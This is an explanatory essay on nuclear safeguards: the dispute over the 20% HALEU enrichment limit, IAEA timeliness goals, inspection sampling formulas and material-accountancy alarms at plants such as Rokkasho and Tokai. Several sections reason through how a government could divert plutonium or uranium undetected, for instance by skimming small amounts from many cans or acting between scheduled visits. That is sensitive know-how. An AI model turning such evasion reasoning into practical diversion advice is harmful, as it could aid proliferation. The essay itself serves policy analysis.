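Kemp and colleagues suggest that American regulators were comfortable with it because HALEU was rare, a single research reactor held little, and it seemed implausible that thieves would strike several reactors at once. The industry representatives who advised the regulators also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU seem a minor risk by comparison. But NRC staff once justified guarding small amounts of plutonium and HEU by arguing that several thefts could add up to a formula quantity.

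Whatever its origins, the line has been useful. It gave reactor designers a clear target, and more than 70 research reactors have switched from HEU to LEU, according to the conference paper *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025). Most people would agree that a reactor running on 19.75% fuel is less dangerous than the same reactor running on 90% fuel.

A limit much lower than 20% would not clearly have been better for those reactors, because fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, which turns into plutonium during operation. Glaser (2005), in *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, therefore assessed the 20% limit by considering all the nuclear material involved in running a reactor, not just the fresh fuel.

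### The dispute over HALEU

Nearly all power reactors run on uranium enriched to below 5% uranium-235. Many of the smaller and more advanced designs in development need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and their developers tend to favour 19.75%. The nuclear industry often applies the term HALEU to anything above 5%, but the argument is about the range from 10% to 20%.

The quantities have changed most. A research reactor needs little fuel, but the US government is funding more than ten power reactor designs whose cores would contain between several hundred and many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Kemp and his co-authors, who include Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, argued in 2024 that these larger quantities remove the main reason for treating HALEU leniently. They concluded that HALEU above about 12% could be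 used in a practical weapon, and that one reactor might hold enough to make one.

They wanted American weapons laboratories to do a new study and an independent body to review it, because the Energy Department is also promoting the fuel. Based on existing evidence, they recommended keeping power reactor fuel below 10% to 12% enrichment. If developers insisted on more, operators should protect security-relevant quantities as Category I material. They expected this to have only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs.

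The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, objected in a reply to the journal that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It said that existing safeguards had been effective, and that making a weapon from the fuel would be highly complex, or even impossible for some fuel types. It also said that any new line should come from international discussions that included the IAEA, not from a unilateral American decision.

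The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes mostly from reactors with small amounts of fuel, which a government that wanted a weapon would have had little reason to raid. The society had a stronger argument when it complained that Kemp and his colleagues had asked for a study and announced its result in advance. They did write that a "key outcome" should be a lower limit, which is an odd instruction to give an independent reviewer.

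The point about unilateral action is also partly persuasive. If the United States stopped selling fuel enriched to 19.75%, other suppliers could keep selling it, and the only current commercial supplier is a Russian company. But the IAEA's members could take years to agree on a new definition, and reactor developers are choosing their fuels now.

In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) dispute the technical case, but their policy argument does not depend on that dispute. They think the limit should come from weighing risks against benefits, and that Kemp and colleagues almost completely dismissed the burden a lower limit would place on nuclear technology. Their approach is sensible, because if HALEU is usable in a weapon in principle but a poor material in practice, physics alone cannot determine how much to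 inconvenience reactor designers.

Both sides asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, to evaluate the risk. In a January letter to *Science*, NNSA (2025) said it was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Jill Hruby, the head of the agency, wrote that the risk depended on the type of reactor and on the fuel's form, quantity and enrichment. That suggests something more detailed than changing a single enrichment limit.

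Hruby left with the change of administration later that month. IPFM reported at the time that the study was still likely to go ahead, but there appears to have been no public announcement since then that it has begun, finished or been dropped. Some of its findings might remain secret, because the agency's earlier evaluations are largely classified.

Under current rules, no stock of HALEU, however large, reaches Category I. In 2025 Lyman proposed that operators protect HALEU much like Category I material once a stock contains about 20 kg of uranium-235. That is four times the Category I amount for HEU, so his proposal would still treat HALEU as the less dangerous material.

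In November 2025 he wrote about the 1977 cable, which the government had recently declassified, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*. He called for an urgent international review of reactors that need HALEU. The IAEA does not appear to have responded publicly in 2026, and its 20% threshold is unchanged.

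Reclassifying the fuel would create a lot of work for the IAEA. Five tonnes of fresh fuel at 19.75% contain about 990 kg of uranium-235, or 13 SQs under the present rules. If the agency treated the fuel as direct-use material, with the same 25 kg value as HEU, it would count as almost 40. Inspectors would also have to check it far more often.

A less drastic option is to keep the definition and inspect HALEU more closely. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, reached a similar conclusion in a paper summarised in *HALEU*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). He thinks the fuel could require more frequent and intensive inspections, perhaps along with multinational control of parts of the fuel cycle. Closer inspection looks like the easiest improvement because the IAEA already has room to adapt its inspections under existing agreements.

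There is still time to decide before the fuel becomes common. The American company Centrus produced a little over 1,900 kg in a demonstration plant between October 2023 and June 2026, and expects its first additional capacity by 2029. After that, a lower limit would mean redesigning reactors and replacing investments that companies had made in good faith.

### What gathers beneath a sharp line

An inspector can measure a sample's enrichment, compare it with the 20% limit and know which rules apply, without having to judge a government's intentions or a bomb-maker's skill. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, note that people widely use this limit in shaping nonproliferation policy, including in commentary on Iran.

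A clear threshold also shows people how far they can go before stricter rules apply. Research reactor fuel is enriched to 19.75% because the rules change at 20%, and designers of power reactors have an extra reason to stay below that level. *Data Needs for Nuclear Material Accounting and Safeguards* (Croce, 2025) reports that American accounting requirements increase sharply at 20%. A company can avoid the added requirements by giving up a quarter of a percentage point of enrichment, which makes almost no difference to the danger. A legal limit on the computing power used to train AI models would create a similar incentive to stay just below it.

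The civilian nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia announced in July 2026 outlines how uranium might eventually be enriched in the kingdom, including to nearly 20%. A plant enriching to that level would produce only indirect-use material, but most of the work needed to reach weapon-grade uranium would be complete. Critics think the deal does too little to prevent proliferation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/3/26* (2026).

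If the line were lowered from 20% to 10%, producers would probably start enriching uranium to just below 10% instead. Urenco, a European enrichment company, already has permission in the United States to enrich uranium up to 10%, where Category II begins. But large amounts of uranium just below 10% are much less worrying than large amounts just below 20%, so a lower line could still reduce the risk.

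A sliding scale would remove the incentive to stop just short of a threshold. The IAEA's agreements already contain such a scale in the effective kilogram, a legal unit used to cap inspection days. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. 100 kg of uranium therefore counts as 3.9 effective kilograms at 19.75% enrichment and 4.0 at 20%, but the same increase in enrichment takes it from about a quarter of an SQ to four-fifths.

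## Fixing how quickly a diversion must be noticed

The IAEA sets a deadline for noticing that a significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material is missing, based on how quickly a government could turn the material into weapon parts.

### How long a government would need

The deadlines start from conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long it would take to turn diverted material into finished metal components for a weapon. The agency worked out which processing steps each material would need and how long they would take. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these figures:

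| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh mixed-oxide fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months |

In the second row, pure compounds are nearer to one week, and mixtures and scrap are nearer to three.

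The estimates assume that the government has prepared everything except the nuclear material. It has built all the plants it needs and tested the processes, perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute metal. It has also made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates leave out the time needed to carry the material to the conversion plant. They also end when the metal parts are finished, so they leave out the time needed to put the weapon together, which is not stated.

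Few governments would be so well prepared, and the preparation takes much longer than the conversion. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, crude reprocessing plant, which could start operating four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. But a government could build such a plant before taking any safeguarded fuel. If nobody found the building site, inspectors at the reactor would notice nothing until the fuel disappeared. The IAEA is therefore right to leave construction time out of the estimate.

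Cochran tested the figure for metal against the Hiroshima bomb. In July 1945, the weapon designers at Los Alamos were still waiting for the last of their HEU. He calculated from estimated production and the shipping dates that they turned the final deliveries into finished components in nine days or less. That bomb used more than one SQ, and a modern design would need only one or two components, so the figure of 7 to 10 days seems reasonable. He thought three weeks was too generous for compounds, because a small shielded laboratory could convert a few SQs of plutonium to metal in a few days.

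### From conversion time to a number of visits

The IAEA's timeliness goal gives inspectors one month to notice that unirradiated direct-use material is missing. They have three months if the material is in irradiated fuel, and a year if it is indirect-use. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA wrote that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The two longer goals match the upper ends of the conversion ranges, but the one-month goal is three to four times the conversion time for metal. This is partly because each category has a single goal, and the unirradiated category includes compounds and scrap as well as metal.

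Larrimore, who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, recounts in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the goals date from the 1970s and lasted forty years with one change. In countries where the IAEA has found no sign of hidden nuclear work, it now allows a year to notice a diversion of spent fuel at reactors.

A goal of one month means that inspectors cannot leave more than a month between checks, because a government could remove the material the day after they left. The minimum number of checks is therefore:

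checks per year = 12 ÷ timeliness goal in months

The interim deadlines apply only while a site holds at least one SQ. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA may make at most one routine inspection a year at a site with five effective kilograms or less.

### A year at four sites

These rules give the following minimum calendar for countries where the ordinary goals apply. Inspectors may also come for other reasons, such as checking a shipment.

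| Site | Material with the shortest deadline | Goal | Yearly stocktaking | Interim checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium store | Separated plutonium | 1 month | 1 | 11 |
| Research reactor with at least one SQ of fresh HEU | Fresh HEU fuel | 1 month | 1 | 11 |
| Power reactor running on low-enriched uranium (LEU) | Plutonium in spent fuel | 3 months | 1 | 3 |
| LEU fuel plant | LEU | 1 year | 1 | 0 |

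The research reactor is the most variable of the four. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm describe a common type, with a thermal power of about 10 megawatts or less and a core at the bottom of a large pool of water. Its fuel is uranium in aluminium-alloy plates, rods or tubes. The deadline is one month for fresh HEU fuel and three months once the fuel counts as irradiated. An operator with less than 25 kg of uranium-235 in fresh HEU fuel, but more than that in irradiated fuel, would therefore see inspectors four times a year instead of twelve.

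If the whole site holds less than one SQ, there are no interim deadlines. PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists as a concern that the IAEA inspects some research reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year.

At the power reactor, the fresh fuel alone would need only a yearly check, and the other three visits are for the spent fuel. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides on safeguards, also gives four inspections a year as normal for light-water reactors, the most common kind. If the operator received mixed-oxide fuel, inspectors would have to visit monthly for as long as an SQ of it stayed unused.

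The amount of material has little effect on the deadline. A fuel plant that makes 500 tonnes of 4% fuel a year handles about 267 SQs, but the one-year goal still requires only one visit.

### The yearly stocktaking and the checks in between

For the yearly visit, the operator takes an inventory and gives inspectors a list of every item on site. Inspectors check the list against the material and the accounting records, and the result closes the accounts for the period.

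An interim check only has to show whether a whole SQ has gone missing since the last visit, so inspectors do not need to do a full accounting of the material. At a plutonium store, they might examine the seals, count the containers and measure a sample of them.

Reactors complicate the yearly visit because inspectors cannot count fuel inside a closed core, and many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings. If a reactor does not open during the year, inspectors check everything outside the core and rely on the seal they put on the core last time. They verify the fuel inside when the operator next opens the reactor.

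Interim checks are harder at bulk plants, because operators cannot stop and clean out the equipment every month. At some large plants, they instead keep detailed running accounts, with an estimate of the material inside each piece of equipment, and share them with the IAEA almost immediately. Inspectors can then draw up a balance much more often than once a year, though the estimates add to its uncertainty.

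### Meeting a deadline without a monthly visit

Seals and cameras shorten inspection visits, but they do not necessarily speed up detection. If an inspector collects a camera's recordings once a month, the IAEA may learn of a removal a month late.

Sending the data straight to the IAEA's headquarters removes that delay, if someone there reviews it promptly. The IAEA began doing this in 1999, and by the end of 2013 it had 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems at 123 facilities, not counting seals. Remote monitoring can replace some visits, but the agency has to buy and maintain the equipment and do more work at headquarters. It also needs the government and the operator to provide suitable conditions.

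The IAEA describes a monitor for research reactors that measures the flow of coolant and the heat it carries away. Inspectors can use these measurements to calculate how much plutonium the reactor has made, and adjust how often they visit.

Inspectors can also make their visits harder to predict. The model agreement normally entitles a government to at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But it lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice.

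Suppose inspectors visit a plutonium store twelve times a year. If they come on the first of every month, a government can remove metal on the second and finish the weapon parts well before they return. Now suppose they draw lots every morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of visiting that day. The chance that they arrive within any given ten days is:

1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 29%

The government can no longer be sure of having ten days undisturbed. But there is also a 36% chance of a whole month without a visit, which would miss the one-month goal. Random visits work best alongside a fixed schedule, or where remote monitoring covers the gaps. The model agreement treats unannounced inspections as a supplement.

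At fuel plants, the IAEA combines random visits at short notice with "mailbox" declarations. The operator regularly sends an electronic record of what it has received, processed and shipped, and cannot change the record afterwards. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the record with what they find at the plant. Because the operator sent the record before it knew they were coming, it cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit.

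Short notice also makes it harder to borrow material from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection. The alternative is to inspect both plants at once, which takes more inspectors. At the time of its 2014 report, the IAEA was using short-notice schemes at 46 facilities in 13 countries and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 countries.

The one-year goal for LEU is too slow for enrichment plants, because the operator could start making HEU. Modern plants use centrifuges, which can settle into a new pattern of production within hours. The IAEA therefore has short-notice access to the centrifuge halls at plants declared to enrich uranium to 5% or less, and can take samples there to check for traces of HEU.

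Even so, in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) simulated several kinds of misuse at a large plant and found them hard to detect in time. They concluded that combining unattended instruments with remote monitoring could help detect misuse sooner.

### How often inspectors kept to the schedule

Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, reports in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) that the agency fully met its timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85% of facilities in 2000 and partly met them at another 7%.

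For partial success, inspectors had to complete their checks in more than 70% of the intervals. At a plutonium store with twelve monthly intervals, nine checks would have been enough and eight would have counted as failure. A missed check gives a government more time to act unobserved, though it is not evidence of diversion.

The IAEA's annual inspection report no longer includes these results. By 2010, it had stopped reporting timeliness separately from the other part of the inspection goal, and the 2015 report gave no figures for either. Heinonen objected that the minimum goals still existed but governments could no longer see whether inspectors had met them. The results matter because a one-month goal gives little protection if inspectors often miss it.

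### When the parts exist before the alarm

The main objection to the goals, which Cochran made in a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, is that a government could finish weapon parts before inspectors return. Suppose inspectors leave a plutonium store on 1 March and are due back on 1 April. If the government removes 8 kg of plutonium metal the night they leave, it could have finished weapon parts by 11 March. If it starts from plutonium oxide, it could have them by 22 March at the latest. The Nuclear Policy 101 slides repeat the argument and conclude that for metal, "Timely detection is not possible".

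The other goals, three months for spent fuel and one year for LEU, are less obviously too long, but they equal the longest conversion times in the IAEA's ranges. A government working faster could finish converting the material before the next check.

Cochran also argued that some countries could work much faster than the ranges suggest. A country with a reprocessing plant could take plutonium that the plant had already separated, skipping the slow step. A hidden enrichment plant would similarly save time for a country starting from LEU. With one type of centrifuge he considered, a government would need about 1,084 machines to make one SQ of HEU a year from natural uranium. It would need only 179 if it diverted reactor fuel enriched to 4% and was willing to waste much of the uranium-235.

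He wanted to set each goal at the lower end of the conversion range. Under the IAEA's ranges, that would mean 52 checks a year instead of 12 at a plutonium store, 12 instead of 4 at a power reactor, and 4 instead of 1 at an LEU fuel plant.

The IAEA has good reasons not to send inspectors every week. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that the agency already lacks the resources to meet its goals at every facility, and that hundreds of the facilities are very low-risk. More visits also mean more disruption, and the model agreement obliges the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. But these reasons do not make a month short enough to notice a diversion in time.

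Defenders of the goals can also point to deterrence. A government that diverts plutonium has to expect discovery within about a month, when it may have the parts for only one weapon. The IAEA expects this risk to discourage diversion, though it accepts that nobody can really measure the effect. Roberts finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a government that decided not to try would leave no evidence either. But deterrence also depends on what happens after discovery. A government that expects only protests, or wants a weapon urgently enough to accept the consequences, may not care whether discovery takes a week or a month.

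How much speed matters also depends on what governments want from safeguards. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Lovett writes that many member states have shifted from wanting to deter diversion towards wanting assurance that none has happened. A government that mainly wants assurance about its neighbours may value one thorough check at the end of the year more than several quick ones, but that check could come much too late for a government that wants enough warning to stop a weapon.

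### Time to confirm and time to act

Detection is only the beginning of a response. For a warning to stop a government from completing its first weapon, the following has to hold:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < conversion time + time for transport and assembly

The timeliness goal covers only the time to detect. An inspector who finds a broken seal or a missing container must then find out whether there is an innocent explanation. If the discrepancy amounts to one SQ or more, the IAEA classifies it as a possible anomaly and investigates further. Heinonen notes that the Safeguards Criteria set separate time limits for resolving anomalies, so the time for this work is in addition to the month allowed for detection.

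If the explanation fails, the agency's staff notify its Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Governments then have to agree on what to do, and the timeliness goal sets no deadline for that.

Plutonium and HEU metal leave too little time to respond. Even if a live camera cut the detection time to zero, the IAEA and its members would have 7 to 10 days, plus the time needed for transport and assembly, to confirm the loss, agree on a response and carry it out. Cochran doubted that this was enough time even to get a report through the Board to the Security Council.

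He was right about this, but it also weakens his case for shorter goals. Weekly visits to a plutonium store would more than quadruple the number of checks and still leave too little time to stop a country from making a weapon. His argument better supports his more drastic proposal, which was to bar countries without nuclear weapons from holding an SQ of separated plutonium or HEU, and from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, even on a small scale. The IAEA has no power to impose such a ban, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

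A monthly check on separated plutonium is still useful because it limits how long a government can hide a diversion and how many more weapons it can make in the meantime. But the check cannot be relied on to give warning in time to prevent the first weapon.

Faster detection would help more with spent fuel. If conversion takes three months and the check comes after three, no time is left to respond. A monthly check, or a remotely monitored camera over the storage pool, would leave about two months. Neither would leave enough time if the government could convert the fuel in one month, the lower end of the IAEA's range.

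Finding the preparations offers the best chance of an earlier warning. Larrimore argues that inspectors should aim to give governments "early warning", in time to prevent a diversion or a sudden rush to a weapon. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available to detect a step towards weapon material, which could include building a secret reprocessing plant. But Larrimore reports hard questions about how often inspectors should look for such work, and whether the IAEA has a legal basis for setting itself a deadline to find it.

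## Choosing how many items to measure

Inspectors who reach a plutonium store on time still have to decide how many containers to measure. They pick a random sample, and its size depends on the chance of missing a diversion that the IAEA will accept.

According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors commonly plan for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%, known as high, medium and low. The target is higher for direct-use material and also depends on the purpose of the check. For example, inspectors can remeasure fewer of the containers they sealed on an earlier visit.

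SAGSI, the agency's advisory group, originally recommended a higher detection probability of at least 90% to 95%, with false alarms less than 5% of the time (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

### The sampling rule

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A government that wants one significant quantity (SQ), or 8 kg, could empty four of them and put the empty cans back on the shelf. Inspectors then choose some cans at random and measure them.

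If they measure n of the N cans, any particular can has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of being left out. The government gets away with it only if all the emptied cans are left out. It had to empty M/x cans, where M is the SQ and x is the material in each can, so the chance of missing the diversion is roughly:

β = (1 − n/N)^(M/x)

Solving for n gives the number of cans to measure:

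n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

The IAEA rounds M/x up to a whole number of cans, and rounds the answer up as well. For this store, N is 200 and M/x is 4, which gives the following samples:

| Detection probability | Accepted chance of a miss (β) | Cans to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 88 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 137 |

Inspectors would have to measure 197 of the 200 cans to be certain of finding an emptied one. Raising the chance of finding one from 50% to 90% takes 56 more measurements, and reaching certainty takes another 109.

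Under this rule, a smaller SQ would require inspectors to measure more cans in a store like this. If the SQ for plutonium were 1 kg, as Cochran and Paine proposed, a government could take one SQ by opening a single can, and inspectors would have to measure 180 cans to have a 90% chance of finding that can.

Repeated checks make a loss much more likely to be found, even if each check has only a 20% chance of finding it. Suppose a government empties four cans just after the yearly stocktaking, and inspectors measure a fresh random sample of 11 cans every month. They have a 20% chance of finding the loss at the first check, 74% by the sixth and 91% by the eleventh. The loss is unlikely to stay hidden all year, but inspectors would probably miss the one-month deadline for noticing it.

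### Empty cans and slightly light ones

The calculation assumes that the government empties each can it takes from. The government could instead take a little from many cans and replace it with something harmless of the same weight.

The IAEA sorts such discrepancies into three kinds. A gross defect means all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, a partial defect means a fraction of it is missing, and a bias defect means only a small part is missing.

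Inspectors need more accurate methods to find smaller defects. They can find gross defects by counting items and checking quickly for radiation. For partial defects, they may weigh items and count neutrons or measure gamma rays, which gives the amount of material to within 1% to 10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. For bias defects, they have to send a small sample of the material to a laboratory, where chemical analysis can be accurate to within 0.1% to 1%.

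But taking less from each can means tampering with more cans, which makes it easier to pick one of them at random. For the same store and a 90% chance of detection, the rule gives:

| What the government takes | Cans affected | Cans to measure | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg from each can | 4 | 88 | Quick radiation check |
| 1 kg from each can | 8 | 51 | Neutron or gamma measurement |
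| 40 g from each can | 200 | 3 | Laboratory analysis |

Inspectors therefore need the slow, expensive measurements least often. They can use all three methods in one sample of 88 cans, sending material from three cans to the laboratory, measuring 48 more with neutron or gamma instruments, and giving the other 37 a quick check. The laboratory and instrument measurements would also reveal an empty can, so all 88 count towards finding a gross defect.

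This works only if each instrument reliably detects the defect it is meant to find. Suppose the neutron instrument has an uncertainty of 10%, and inspectors investigate only when a can appears to be missing more than 30%, to avoid false alarms. If a government takes 400 g from each of 20 cans, each of those cans is missing only 20%. The instrument would flag about one in six of the tampered cans it measured, and the quick check would flag none. The plan's chance of detecting the diversion would fall from 90% to about 66%.

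Planners therefore have to assume that the government knows the instruments' weak spots. *INSPECT*, a Pacific Northwest Laboratory paper, describes computer programs for inspection planning, which rate each plan by the chance of detecting a diverter who chooses the best available strategy.

### Fresh reactor fuel under the same rule

Low-enriched uranium (LEU) looks much easier to check. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) modelled a fuel plant holding 2,016 finished rods, each containing 2.9 kg of uranium enriched to 3%. At that enrichment one SQ is 2,500 kg of uranium, so a government would have to take 863 rods to obtain one SQ. The rule requires inspectors to measure six rods for a 90% chance of detection, two for 50% and one for 20%.

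Six rods are far fewer than 88 cans, but most of the difference is due to the size of the stock. The rods contain 2.3 SQs and the cans contain 50. When one SQ is spread over many items, the rule simplifies to:

n ≈ number of SQs in the store × ln(1/β)

Inspectors need about 2.3 measurements for each SQ in a store to have a 90% chance of detection, 0.7 for 50% and 0.2 for 20%. If the fuel store also held 50 SQs, it would contain 125 tonnes of uranium in about 43,000 rods. Inspectors would then need 115 measurements for a 90% chance, which is more than they need for the plutonium store.

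The sampling rule therefore does not by itself direct more effort to the more dangerous material. Inspectors spend less effort on LEU because one SQ of it is so large, they can accept a lower detection probability, and they come less often. With a target detection probability of 50%, the 43,000 rods would need 35 measurements once a year. The plutonium store would need 88 at the yearly stocktaking, plus a total of 121 across the 11 checks in between if inspectors used a 20% detection probability for those.

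Finished fuel also has a drawback, because inspectors cannot easily take a laboratory sample once the operator has sealed the pellets in a rod. Reardon and his co-authors concluded that inspectors could find gross defects if they had enough staff, but probably could not detect partial or bias defects introduced after the pellets went into the rods without an added measure such as camera surveillance. Reardon's team preferred that inspectors sample pellets at the loading station, scan some finished rods and do simpler checks on the assemblies.

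### When the records are honest

Sampling catches a government that falsifies its records, because a can holds less than its label states. It does not catch diversion into the material unaccounted for (MUF), where a government takes plutonium out of a bulk plant's pipes and honestly records what is left. Inspectors could then measure every can in the plant and find every label correct.

The loss would appear only in the plant's overall balance:

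MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Combining the measurement errors in all four terms gives the standard deviation of the MUF, σ, which indicates how far from zero the MUF is likely to fall if nothing is missing. The IAEA's standard values for σ, as a share of the material the plant handles, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

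At a large reprocessing plant, a σ of 1% is a lot of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Japan's Rokkasho plant, used the plant as an example in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009). Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so about 8,000 kg of plutonium would pass through annually, and a σ of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten SQs.

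### Setting the alarm

Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an investigation. Honest operators will often set off a low threshold by accident, but inspectors will miss real losses if the threshold is high.

Suppose they accept a false alarm in one year out of 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to be 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. The plant's chances of setting off the alarm are then:

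| Plutonium actually missing | In SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The alarm is barely more likely to go off when a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing than when nothing is.

The last row follows from a general formula. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ, so the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is:

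1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990. He got 246 kg, because he assumed slightly less plutonium. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's paper in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that its conclusions still held.

Lyman also argued for accepting more false alarms. After the attacks of September 2001, people put up with much stricter screening at airports, and he thought plutonium deserved at least as much caution. Kuperman and his co-authors, who include Lyman, later warned that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch the system off.

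At a plant the size of Rokkasho, the choice of alarm threshold makes little difference. If inspectors accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, their chance of noticing a missing SQ would rise from 6% to only 23%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to set the threshold so low that a plant with nothing missing would set off the alarm in 94 years out of 100. To detect a missing SQ reliably, inspectors need better measurements or a different kind of evidence.

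For a time, the IAEA lowered its target instead. It adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on 3.29σ, the loss that measurements at a given plant could be expected to reveal. At Rokkasho, the goal would have been to detect the loss of about 30 bombs' worth of plutonium. The IAEA dropped this goal from its 1991 Safeguards Criteria. Lyman writes that some people saw the removal as a stricter standard, but that it could also have been a way to hide how poor the measurements were. The second reading seems at least partly right, since dropping the goal did not make any plant's measurements more accurate.

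### Balancing the books more often

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to draw up a balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through between balances. If Rokkasho processed 8,000 kg over 50 working weeks, it would handle 160 kg a week. An error of 1% would then be 1.6 kg, and 3.29σ would be 5.3 kg, less than one SQ. Miller found that weekly stocktakings could in principle detect the abrupt diversion of an SQ at a large plant.

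A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to produce anything. *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards* (Cochran, 1998) makes the same objection.

Some large plants avoid the shutdowns by keeping running accounts, known as near-real-time accountancy, but their estimates of how much material is inside the equipment can be rough. Kuperman and his co-authors report that one system at Rokkasho, designed for fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, had a total uncertainty of 6%. If the equipment contained 100 kg of plutonium, the estimate could easily be wrong by 6 kg, most of an SQ.

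Frequent balances also help less against a slow diversion. If the weekly errors of 1.6 kg were random, they would partly cancel out and grow to only about 11 kg over 50 weeks. But some errors are systematic, such as when a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% too high every week, and these may add up to the full 80 kg by the end of the year. Repeating the measurement with the same instrument does not reduce this error.

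More tests also produce more false alarms. The glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability. A plant that ran a test with that probability every week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors were independent.

### Watching the plant

Since accountancy cannot detect the loss of one SQ at such a plant, the IAEA adds other measures. Some reprocessing plants have seals on their tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras on the spent fuel pool and on the route to the cell where machines chop up the fuel. Unattended instruments monitor the solutions as they move through the process, so inspectors can compare the readings with what the operator declares. Radiation detectors at openings can reveal nuclear material leaving by the wrong route.

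Inspectors can also stay at the plant continuously, but this is expensive. In 2009, the International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed short-notice random inspections instead for operating commercial plants, as part of a plan to monitor the nuclear powers under a future treaty. Johnson also thought inspectors could do many of the additional checks on random visits.

Kuperman and his co-authors note that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, because there are too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. They also criticise a compromise at Rokkasho, where the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money. The operator could try to tamper with the samples there, which are needed for the most accurate measurements.

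### What happened at plants in Japan

Japan has cooperated closely with the IAEA, which has never accused it of blocking inspections to divert material. Japan's plants therefore show how well accountancy works under favourable conditions.

At a plant in Tokai that made mixed-oxide fuel, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the material. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator, the state corporation PNC, had developed a system with the Los Alamos laboratory to measure the powder in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken at least one SQ.

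The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The company then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. That was more than two years after the disclosure, compared with a timeliness goal of one month.

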